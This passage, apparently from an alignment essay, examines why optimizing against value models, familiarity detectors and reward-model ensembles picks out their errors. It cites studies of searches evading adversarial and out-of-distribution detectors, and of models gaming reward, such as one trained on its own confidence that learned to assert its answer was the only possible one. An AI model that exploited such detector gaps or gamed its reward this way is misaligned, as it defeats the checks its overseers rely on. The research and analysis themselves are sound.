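Each squared reading averages 1, so a real patient's log density is on average 10 below the maximum. A plan that held all 20 readings exactly at their averages would reach the maximum. Its density would be e^10, or about 22,000, times that of a typical real patient, so the detector would rate it as extremely familiar. Yet real patients are typically about √20, or 4.5, standard deviations from the average point, and only one in a thousand comes closer than about 2.4. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the gap in log density grows in proportion to the number of readings.

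The US Air Force found the same pattern in body measurements from its 1950 survey of flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers the middle 25 to 30%. Of 4,063 men, 1,055 were of approximately average height, and 302 of those also had an approximately average chest circumference. Two men remained after nine measurements and none after ten.

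Neural networks that estimate density can fail in the same way. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a network trained on small photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing, gave an entirely black image the highest density of any image tested, although it never generated such an image.

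If most patients in the records were doing well, a planner that maximises the value score tends to end up near the average patient. Average readings are then close to healthy ones, so a value model that rewards healthy readings scores highest near the point that the detector rates as most familiar. Maximising the score therefore also improves the familiarity rating.

Nalisnick and colleagues propose a test that rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. It would catch the perfectly average patient. But in the 20-reading example, the test checks only the distance from the average point, and a great many combinations of readings lie at the usual distance. The planner could pass by letting the readings vary a little, as they do in real patients. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail when new data fall inside the region where ordinary data usually fall.

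When a drug steadies the readings while the heart fails, the readings are familiar but their relation to the patient's health is new. Examining the readings more closely would not reveal this, so a detector needs other information, such as the list of drugs, the doses, or a direct measurement of the heart. If the detector checks the drugs, the planner may find a combination of common drugs that has the same effect.

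### Yudkowsky's argument about uncertainty

Yudkowsky made a general argument of this kind in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, which is named after Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. He considered an AI that is unsure what people value and uses its own uncertainty as the detector, avoiding plans it is unsure about.

Besides true value V and the AI's estimate U, the argument uses a formal target T, which is the rule the designers have used to define value for the AI. The AI treats U as its best current estimate of T. The designers hope that the AI will be uncertain about T wherever U is a poor guide to V, and will therefore avoid those cases.

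A wide search will exploit any gap in that match. One kind of gap occurs when the AI underestimates its uncertainty about T for a plan. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction has the same weakness. The other kind occurs when the AI is rightly certain about T for a plan, but T differs from V. Better statistics would not fix this second kind, because the AI has made no statistical error.

Yudkowsky concludes that the protection can disappear as the AI learns. Suppose the designers define human values by reference to the human brain. A young AI knows little about brains, so it is uncertain about T and treats human behaviour as evidence, such as people telling it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the definition implies giving people heroin. People shouting "stop" no longer changes its estimate, because it already has all the information that T requires.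 The definition was wrong from the beginning, and only the AI's ignorance had kept it from the bad plan.

The same failure could happen in the hospital without any brain scans. Suppose the value model's target is what clinicians would conclude from a patient's chart. With a few thousand records, the model is uncertain about unusual charts, and the planner avoids them. With ten million records, the model can predict the clinicians' conclusion from almost any chart, including one that would mislead them. Its uncertainty has correctly gone down, so it no longer keeps the planner away from misleading charts.

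Yudkowsky accepts that learning more can help, because errors that came from a poor estimate of T tend to go away as U approaches T. The damage comes from a mistake in T itself, so the argument is only as strong as the case for expecting such a mistake. A mistake seems reasonable to expect, given how hard it is to list the ways a concept like "well" can splinter.

Keeping the AI very uncertain also causes problems. If nothing can resolve its uncertainty, human behaviour can't be strong evidence about T, and the AI may again ignore people who tell it to stop. If it is cautious enough never to underestimate the danger, it may never act. Yudkowsky expects that programmers would then switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and that the search would find the flaws in their definition of "safe".

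### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by imagining that people do the checking. In his thought experiment, an evil superintelligent AI can act only by designing possible future worlds and showing them to human inspectors, who choose whether to make one real. The AI would design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a whole world, which leaves the AI plenty of room to hide the suffering.

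Armstrong then argues that a siren world could arise without an evil AI designing it. If such a world can be designed, it is already among the possible worlds, so a search through all of them for the one that best satisfies the inspectors could find it.

Armstrong also describes a *marketing world*, which does the most to impress inspectors but need not hide anything terrible. This is his answer to the objection that good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds, since it is surely simpler for a world to be good than to contain both suffering and the machinery to conceal it. A world that devotes everything to seeming good can outscore a good world on any inspection, because people in a good world get on with their lives and few of them keep announcing how happy they are. The marketing world may still be bad in most other ways.

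The two kinds of world correspond to separate assumptions in the calculation with 10,000 plans. The siren world shows only that misses can exist. The marketing world gives a reason to think misses score 8 when good plans score around 5. Misses would do little harm if they didn't outscore good plans. Armstrong argues that marketing worlds would score higher but doesn't measure by how much, so the size of the gap is unknown. Extra checks don't obviously help, because the search criteria include every check the inspectors use. If the inspectors add automated filters, the search finds whatever does best on the filters and the inspection combined. Armstrong proposes limiting the search instead, for example by picking at random among the worlds that seem acceptable.

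### How far the argument reaches

The most direct objection is that misses may be too rare to find. The argument does not establish their real rate, but if only one candidate in a trillion were a miss, a search over ten million plans would find one about once in 100,000 runs, and the detector would be good enough for most purposes.

Some evidence suggests that developers can forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to make a model produce a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. Most of the probabilities were tiny, but the largest grew in a regular way with the number of prompts. Extrapolating from 900 prompts, Jones and colleagues predicted the risk from the worst of 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

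This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues, who show that past accuracy alone cannot establish what will happen later. Jones and colleagues looked directly at the most dangerous cases in their sample and assumed that the trend among them would continue. That assumption held when all the prompts came from the same source. It is less safe for a planner that uses each score to choose what to try next, because its later candidates come from a different source than its earlier ones.

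Another fair objection is that real planners often search narrowly. With 128 candidates, the chance of a miss winning in the example is about 1 in 8,000. A hospital that ran one such search for each of 8,000 patients should still expect a miss to win about once, but that is much better than searching ten million plans per patient and going wrong for nearly all of them. Staff could also compare a bad decision with thousands of sound ones.

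But counting candidates can make a search look narrower than it is. Arbital points out that a system can improve a plan step by step, following the direction in which the plan's score rises, without listing the alternatives. The system is still selecting from a huge space, and it will still move toward plans that the value model scores too high.

In a comment on Arbital's page about unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that "maximise this, but not by these bad methods" looks doomed, and so thought people were unlikely to build it. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives Christiano favoured would also end up maximising something over a rich space of options. A familiarity detector is a better design than a list of bans because it permits what resembles past cases and blocks everything else, which is close to what Arbital recommends. But it is unclear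 whether anyone can draw the boundary of "resembles past cases" well enough, and Yudkowsky warns that a search might exploit errors there too.

Yudkowsky also admits that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, so harder selection keeps raising expected true value. *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* fills part of this gap, for errors that are independent of true value. Its results do not cover a detector, whose effect depends on how its misses are distributed among the highest scores.

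The missing conditions may have to do with how complicated the input is. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the two-variable normal case is harmless because it has no complicated input for a search to manipulate. A neural network that takes thousands of numbers as input does, and the problem there may be the same as that of adversarial examples.

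## What do adversarial examples show about detectors?

Adversarial examples let researchers run a search against a detector and then check the result. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and anyone can see that a picture shows a horse, whereas nobody can look up the true value of an untried treatment plan. The classifier's confidence in its label corresponds to the value score U, and a misfire is an image that it labels confidently but wrongly. Some detectors failed before anyone searched for their mistakes.

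### Failures that need no adversary

Density networks can assign a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and calculated the average number of bits needed to encode each number in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New photographs from the same collection needed 3.46 bits per number, while pictures of house numbers needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical house-number picture had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph.

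Two other kinds of density network made the same mistake, and a network trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. But a network trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density. For one simplified kind of network, Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the gap by how much the images in each collection vary. Data that vary less can sit closer to the centre, like the patient who is average in every way.

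A simpler detector flags inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this fails for ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, so one class's score moves further above the others and the classifier's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The only exceptions are ties, which are very unlikely in a trained network.

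A value model built this way would have the same weakness as the drug score that kept rising linearly with the dose. Far enough along any such path, its score changes at a constant rate, which may be zero, whatever happens to true value.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. So Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on valid images, using CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.1.

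| Images shown | Ordinary training | Also trained to be unsure about random noise | Also trained to be unsure about searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise found by searching for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training the classifier on random noise completely fixed the problem for random noise but hardly helped against a search. Training it on the results of a search helped even when the later search was five times as long as the one used in training. Neither kind of training made the classifier less confident about photographs of objects it had never learned.

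### Ten detectors that did not hold

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the adversarial changes to them were usually too small for people to see. Some of the detectors were extra neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. Others used statistical tests, or checked whether the label stayed the same when random parts of the classifier were switched off.

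Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on images made to fool only the classifier and on images made to fool the classifier and pass the detector. Even on the first kind, six of the detectors did much worse than their developers had believed. One detector that caught 99% of images made by simple methods caught only 81% of those made by a stronger method, and it flagged 28% of ordinary images.

All ten detectors failed when the search took the detector into account. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple images. Here are three of the results.

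| Detector | Images | Caught when the search ignored the detector | Caught when the search took it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an added "adversarial" label | Digits | 98.5% | 0% |
| Separate detection network | Digits | 98% | 0% |
| Random changes to the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 2% |

Evading the first two detectors required changes about 10% larger than fooling the classifier alone. Evading the third required changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered the third detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work.

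One detector measured familiarity by comparing an image with training images of the same label, using the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more familiar than the originals, even though the search did not target the detector. One would expect this from a detector that shares the classifier's features.

Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner ran the search against a substitute classifier and detector, trained in the same way on different images of digits. The images the search found fooled the hidden originals 98% of the time.

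### Why a failed search is weak evidence

In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to get past the randomised detector, it caught 60% of the images. They suspected that their search was at fault, and after they changed how the search measured progress, 98% of the images got through. Because a better search can only lower a detection rate, the 60% was only an upper bound, and a tester who had stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly good.

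Easy test images can also make a detector look better than it is. One detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of an image are nearly always black, and adversarial changes usually made some of them slightly brighter. That pattern is a quirk of MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the detector found no difference between normal and adversarial images.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers test a detector on more than one dataset, use the strongest search available, and show that even a search designed to evade the detector fails. They also ask developers to report false alarms, because a detector that flags every input will catch every adversarial example. For the hospital, this means testing the detector on plans from a search that is at least as strong as the planner's own and is also designed to get past the detector.

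### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial image is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a system with a detector is robust at distance e around an original image x. It labels x correctly without flagging it, and for every image within distance e of x, it either gives the correct label or raises a flag. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never flags anything and is robust at distance e/2:

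1. The classifier receives an image z, which is at most e/2 from the unknown original x. If the detector does not flag z, the classifier uses the system's label. That label is correct, because z is within distance e of x.
2. If the detector flags z, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of z for one that the detector does not flag. At least one exists, because x itself is that close and the detector does not flag it.
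3. The classifier uses the label of whichever unflagged image w it finds. The distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w, or e/2 + e/2 = e. The system's robustness therefore covers w, and since w has no flag, its label is correct.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Step 2 could take too long for this classifier to be practical. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr points to evidence that too little data, rather than too little computing power, limits how robust classifiers can be. A very robust classifier of this kind would therefore still be surprising.

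Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. One detector's developers reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance (1.45), where the best known classifier reached 30%. For another detector, the search was allowed to change a digit by more than the average distance to the nearest example of a different digit, so it could have replaced a 3 with an 8. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed sets of adversarial images, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

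The reduction leaves open the possibility of robust detection. People can recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers, and therefore robust detectors, can presumably exist. It also doesn't prove any of the 12 claims false, because unlimited computing power during classification might help. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at e. Detection therefore has a real advantage, since it can cover changes twice as large.

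The proof also requires an original image with a known correct label and a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A planner's new treatment plan may not be a small change to any plan whose value people know, so the result is weak evidence about how hard it is to detect bad plans far from past practice.

### Unfamiliar images made to look familiar

Those detectors checked for signs of tampering, but the hospital's detector has to recognise unfamiliar plans. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested image detectors on the corresponding task, which was to tell familiar images, from CIFAR-10, from unfamiliar ones in eight other collections. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing and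 0 means it gets every pair the wrong way round.

One detector scored 0.995 on unaltered images. It scored 0.000 after a search changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

That test altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. A planner can choose its proposals but can't rewrite past records, so a test that alters only the unfamiliar images is a closer comparison. On that test, the same detector scored 0.495, about as good as guessing. Some other detectors did much worse, including one whose score fell from 0.975 to 0.172.

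Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested detectors that other researchers had designed to resist such changes. The best of these scored 0.415 when both kinds of image were altered. Some had scored higher in their developers' tests because those tests altered images to fool the classifier instead of the detector. In one comparison, a detector scored 0.813 against a search aimed at the classifier and 0.544 against one aimed at the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, which they trained on altered images, scored 0.943 on unaltered images, 0.862 when the search altered only the unfamiliar ones, and 0.693 when it altered both kinds.

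Even that result depended on which unfamiliar images the test used. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) tested the 2022 detector on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, and its score fell to 0.371. The 2022 average had included much easier collections, such as handwritten digits. The detector from *RODEO* (2025) varied just as widely in Mirzaei and Mathis's tests, scoring 0.851 on one collection of scenes and 0.378 on CIFAR-100.

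Mirzaei and Mathis designed a network in which small disturbances to the internal features tend to die out. It scored 0.882 on unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and 0.801 on altered ones. This is a large improvement, but on altered images the detector still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) add random noise to 25 copies of an image and check how much a detector's output varies among them. When a search altered unfamiliar images to look familiar, five standard detectors scored between 0.03 and 0.18, while versions using the new method scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Raising the noise from very little to a lot improved one version's score on altered images from 0.19 to 0.50 but lowered its score on unaltered images from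 0.91 to 0.59.

Stoica and colleagues also ran a search against the complete method, and it did less damage than a search against the underlying detector. This is only partly reassuring, because the search against the complete method could have used the images that the simpler search found. Its weaker result shows that it missed the worst cases.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar results, with scores of 0.55 to 0.67 on three collections when the search accounts for every part of the defence. Small adversarial changes are also still difficult to detect. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary images and had a robust accuracy of only 21 to 23% against a search that used knowledge of how the detector worked.

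Heavily altered images can also evade detectors. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) uses such images. A distance detector caught all of them when the search was run without regard to the detector, but none when evading it was part of the search. The images that evaded it needed no larger changes and fooled the classifier at least as often. A second detector, built from separate data, also missed all of these images.

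### An attacker wants an error, a planner wants a high score

An attacker keeps searching until it finds an error, whereas a planner carries out whichever plan scores highest, which may be a good one. An attack that succeeds every time shows that misses are plentiful and that a search can find them, but not how often a miss would outscore the best good plan, which determines the planner's choice.

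In Hein and colleagues' experiment, noise found by search had an average confidence of 1.000, compared with 0.949 for real photographs. This is only a little evidence about the scores, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and the noise might only have tied with the clearest photographs. Value scores often have no such ceiling, and without one a misfire could outscore every good plan by a wide margin.

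The planner also has more room to search. Researchers keep the changes to an image small so that the correct label stays obvious, but the planner has no such limit. Even with small changes, if each of an image's 3,072 numbers can move up or down by as many as eight steps, there are 17^3,072 versions of the image, or roughly 10^3,780. A detector robust to all of them would still offer no assurance about treatments unlike any in the hospital's records.

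But distance from the training data can help the detector. An untried drug at an enormous dose is easy to flag if the detector measures drugs and doses directly. Hein and colleagues proved that in another type of network, which scores an input by its distance from training examples, confidence falls to the level of guessing far from the data. This prevents one kind of error but doesn't guarantee that the detector works on every input, because an unfamiliar plan can still be close to familiar ones by the chosen measure.

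The best reason to expect a planner to do less damage than an attacker is that the planner has to act in the world. An attacker can set every number in an image separately, but the hospital's planner can choose only drugs and doses, and the patient's body determines the readings. So there may be no treatment that produces the exact readings needed to fool the detector.

How much protection this gives depends on where the readings come from. The planner has to score plans before anyone carries them out, so it uses predicted readings. If a learned model predicts them, the search can favour plans that the model gets wrong, including plans whose predicted readings no real patient could have. Some planners also control the input directly. A chatbot chooses every word that its reward model scores, so adversarial tests of reward models are a closer comparison than altered photographs.

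The search method also matters. Most of the attacks on image detectors used the network's internal workings to find which changes would help, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues needed only ten steps to lower a score from 0.995 to zero. A planner that draws 100 candidates and keeps the best doesn't have that guidance. *HALO* (2025), which presents another robust detector, reports that attacks without access to those workings were somewhat less effective. Stoica and colleagues found that such attacks could not reliably fool their method unless the changes were much larger than usual.

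The image results therefore probably overstate the danger from a planner that only samples a few candidates. They are more relevant to a planner that improves a plan step by step, guided by the value model's internal workings. Training can also give a planner some of this guidance indirectly, if designers reward it for plans that score well and pass the detector.

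## Does disagreement among several value models reveal the error?

A search against one value model tends to find plans that the model overrates. A second model, trained separately, may not overrate the same plans. If the models' mistakes are independent, averaging their scores reduces the error, and a wide spread among the scores suggests a mistake.

Suppose the hospital has five value models whose errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A search over 1,000 equally good plans would pick one that the average overrates by about 1.4, whereas a search using a single model would pick one overrated by about 3.2. The spread of the five scores helps with larger mistakes. If one model overrates a plan by 10 and the other four are right, the average is 2 too high, but the scores have a standard deviation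 of 4. A planner that ranks plans by the average minus one standard deviation would rank this plan lower than if no model had made a mistake.

### Early tests with reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement was a poor guide to error. They made several copies of one language model pretrained to predict text in a very large collection, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries.

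In Gleave and Irving's first test, the system chose 4,096 comparisons to learn from by picking, out of every 16, the one on which the models disagreed most. This made the models no more accurate than picking comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving then measured the link between disagreement and error directly, using labels from a model trained on the full dataset so that they knew the right answers exactly. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and at best 0.36, with 42 models, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

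Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results with an ensemble under search pressure. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true value, so they could check every answer. They used its preferences to train five far smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

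With best-of-K and up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved the true score of the chosen answers by up to about 30% over single reward models. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisier labels, the true score still fell under heavy search if the planner used the plain average, but not if it used either of the more cautious rules. Under reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model towards higher-scoring answers, the cautious rules reduced the fall in true score, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model.

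The variance among the five reward models showed that training on their average score let the language model exploit errors that only some of them made. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on the average score, but only about 20% when the score included a penalty for variance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models in each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on new human comparisons, but they diverged once a search chose the answers. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time.

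Separate pretraining made the ensembles better. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model preferred the choice of a separately pretrained ensemble to the original language model's summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Some errors survived anyway:

- About 8% of the answers in the human data for a chat assistant were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's score, about half the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the five members had the same effect when used alone.
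- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passages they shared with the original text. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this.
- When the reward models judged factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. The human data may also explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. Every reward model can exaggerate the same slight human preference for length, whereas changing the random seed mostly produces errors that differ from model to model.

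### Shared error and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why an ensemble can remove some errors and leave others untouched. In the simplest version, J value models score a plan, and the error of model j is

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every model, and u_j is the individual error of model j. All of these average zero across plans and are independent of one another. Averaging the scores leaves c as it was and shrinks only the individual part:

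variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. True value and c are the same in every score, so both cancel when one subtracts the mean, which leaves

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. The table compares two ensembles of five models.

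| | Mostly shared error | Only individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 4 | 0 |
| Var(u) | 0.05 | 5 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.04 | 4 |
| Variance of the average's error | 4.01 | 1 |
| Average overrating of the best of 1,000 equally good plans, if errors are normal | 6.5 | 3.2 |

One ensemble overrates its chosen plan by twice as much as the other, although its models disagree only a hundredth as much. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would hardly help, because this ensemble's five scores for a plan typically differ by only about 0.2.

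Adding models reduces only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble whose scores are close to the true reward is safer to optimise, and derives how fast averaging over separate training runs brings the scores closer. But if every run learns to favour lists, the average will favour lists too, however many runs it includes.

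A standard formula converts the correlation between models' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This never exceeds 1/ρ, however large J becomes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine leading language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence implied, contradicted or left open another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with similar correlations could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

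Kohli included many items on which people disagree, but item difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Both studies used fixed test items. Shared errors could do more harm in a search, because a search favours whatever the models' average overrates, and averaging has already reduced the errors particular to single models.

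### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic might seem able to extract the shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions:

1. Each model's score for a plan x is its true value plus that model's error: U_j(x) = V(x) + e_j(x).
2. Take any function h(x) that averages zero across the candidate plans. Imagine a second world in which the true value of each plan is V(x) + h(x) and each model's error is e_j(x) − h(x).
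3. In the second world, each score is V(x) + h(x) + e_j(x) − h(x), which is U_j(x) again. Every model gives every plan the same score in both worlds, and the errors still average zero.
4. Any calculation that uses only the scores therefore gives the same result in both worlds. But the error of the ensemble's average differs between them by h(x), which can be as large as one likes.

Suppose all ten hospital models give a score of 9 to the plan with the drug that lifts the patient's mood. The plan may really be worth 9, or it may be worth −5, with every model overrating it by 14. An eleventh score of 9 would be consistent with both possibilities.

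The proof shows that evidence about the size of shared errors has to come from something other than disagreement among the models. It does not show that these errors are common or large. One source of evidence is an assumption about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab mention CARE, a method that assumes the models' scores reflect true quality plus some common influences with a particular structure, and can then separate the two. The separation is only as reliable as that assumption, so for the hospital, someone would have to know in advance how a mood-lifting drug might mislead all ten models.

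### How much error the search can select

Selected error grows slowly with the number of candidates for an ensemble, as it does for a single model. Afrin and Shihab assume that extreme errors in the average score are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the planner picks the highest average score among K candidates, then

expected overrating of the chosen plan ≤ √(2v ln K)

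expected loss compared with the best candidate ≤ 2√(2v ln K)

These limits leave out any error that raises every candidate's score equally, because it cannot affect the choice.

To derive the first limit, let z be the largest of the K errors and λ any positive number. Then e^(λz) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K errors, and the assumption about extreme errors limits the average of each term to e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that z is on average at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 ln K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula. The second limit holds because the chosen plan scored at least as high as the truly best one. Any shortfall in its true value is therefore at most the difference between the two plans' errors, which cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

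In the example with mostly shared error, v is 4.01 and the first limit is 7.44 with 1,000 candidates. An infinite number of similar models would lower that limit only to 7.43.

The candidates do not have to be independent, and the planner may use earlier scores to decide what to try next. But the assumption must then hold for every new candidate, given everything the planner has already seen, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a language model learns that lists score well and starts to write more of them. If the reward models all overrate lists, the errors on its next answers no longer average zero, and the limits do not apply. Afrin and Shihab say that repeated training can break the condition in this way, by moving the model towards answers on which the scores are unreliable.

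### Measuring the error from outside

Learning v requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an expert's rating or an automatic check of the answer. Subtracting that measure from the ensemble's average score estimates the ensemble's error. If the measure contains noise η, every model's estimated error contains the same −η. The noise is therefore indistinguishable from an error the models share, and it leaves the disagreement among them unchanged.

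Afrin and Shihab fix this by using two outside measures with independent noise, η₁ and η₂. If ē is the error of the ensemble's average, the two estimates of it are ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. Their product averages Var(ē), because every term containing noise averages zero. In a simulation where the correct variance was 0.625, adding noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate from a single measure to 1.626, while the estimate from two measures was 0.623.

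The method requires the noise in each measure to be unrelated to the noise in the other and to the ensemble's errors. If both measures overrate lists as the ensemble does, the subtraction removes the shared error along with the true value, and the ensemble looks accurate. Two more reward models are therefore weak choices for the measures, and a mathematical check and an expert's opinion would be a better pair.

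Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. In one audit, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using the four to choose among 32 answers from one small language model overrated the winner by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single reward model. The quality gap between the winner and the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62. The audit measured errors against one other reward model, so some of the apparent shared error may be that model's noise.

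A second audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. For each of 120 test problems, up to five reward models chose among 32 answers from a weak language model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. The average score of all five reward models picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and the best single model, as judged on separate problems, did so for 7.5%. Averaged over every choice of single model, using five models instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Four other ways of combining the models (taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, weighting the models by their measured errors, and CARE) gave between 9.2% and 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the plain average.

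On the same problems, Afrin and Shihab tried to use outside measurements to set a guaranteed limit on the winner's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the variance they were estimating was typically about 0.017. In all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, the resulting limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. A useful limit would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

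Outside measures are hardest to find where people most need them. Scores from two reward models that Afrin and Shihab kept out of the ensembles had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on answers to open-ended prompts. At least one of the two models must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, but their scores don't show which.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics, using its own confidence that each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that no other answer was logically possible. Averaging its confidence with that of three models from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent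 the collapse, because the trained model found stock phrases that most of the models accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts then revealed the correct answers at the evaluation stage for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. The model had no information about which problems these were while it wrote its answers, so using a trick that worked only on unchecked problems was risky on every problem. The hospital could do something similar by independently examining a random sample of patients, but only for plans that are safe enough to carry out.

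### Training on the disagreements

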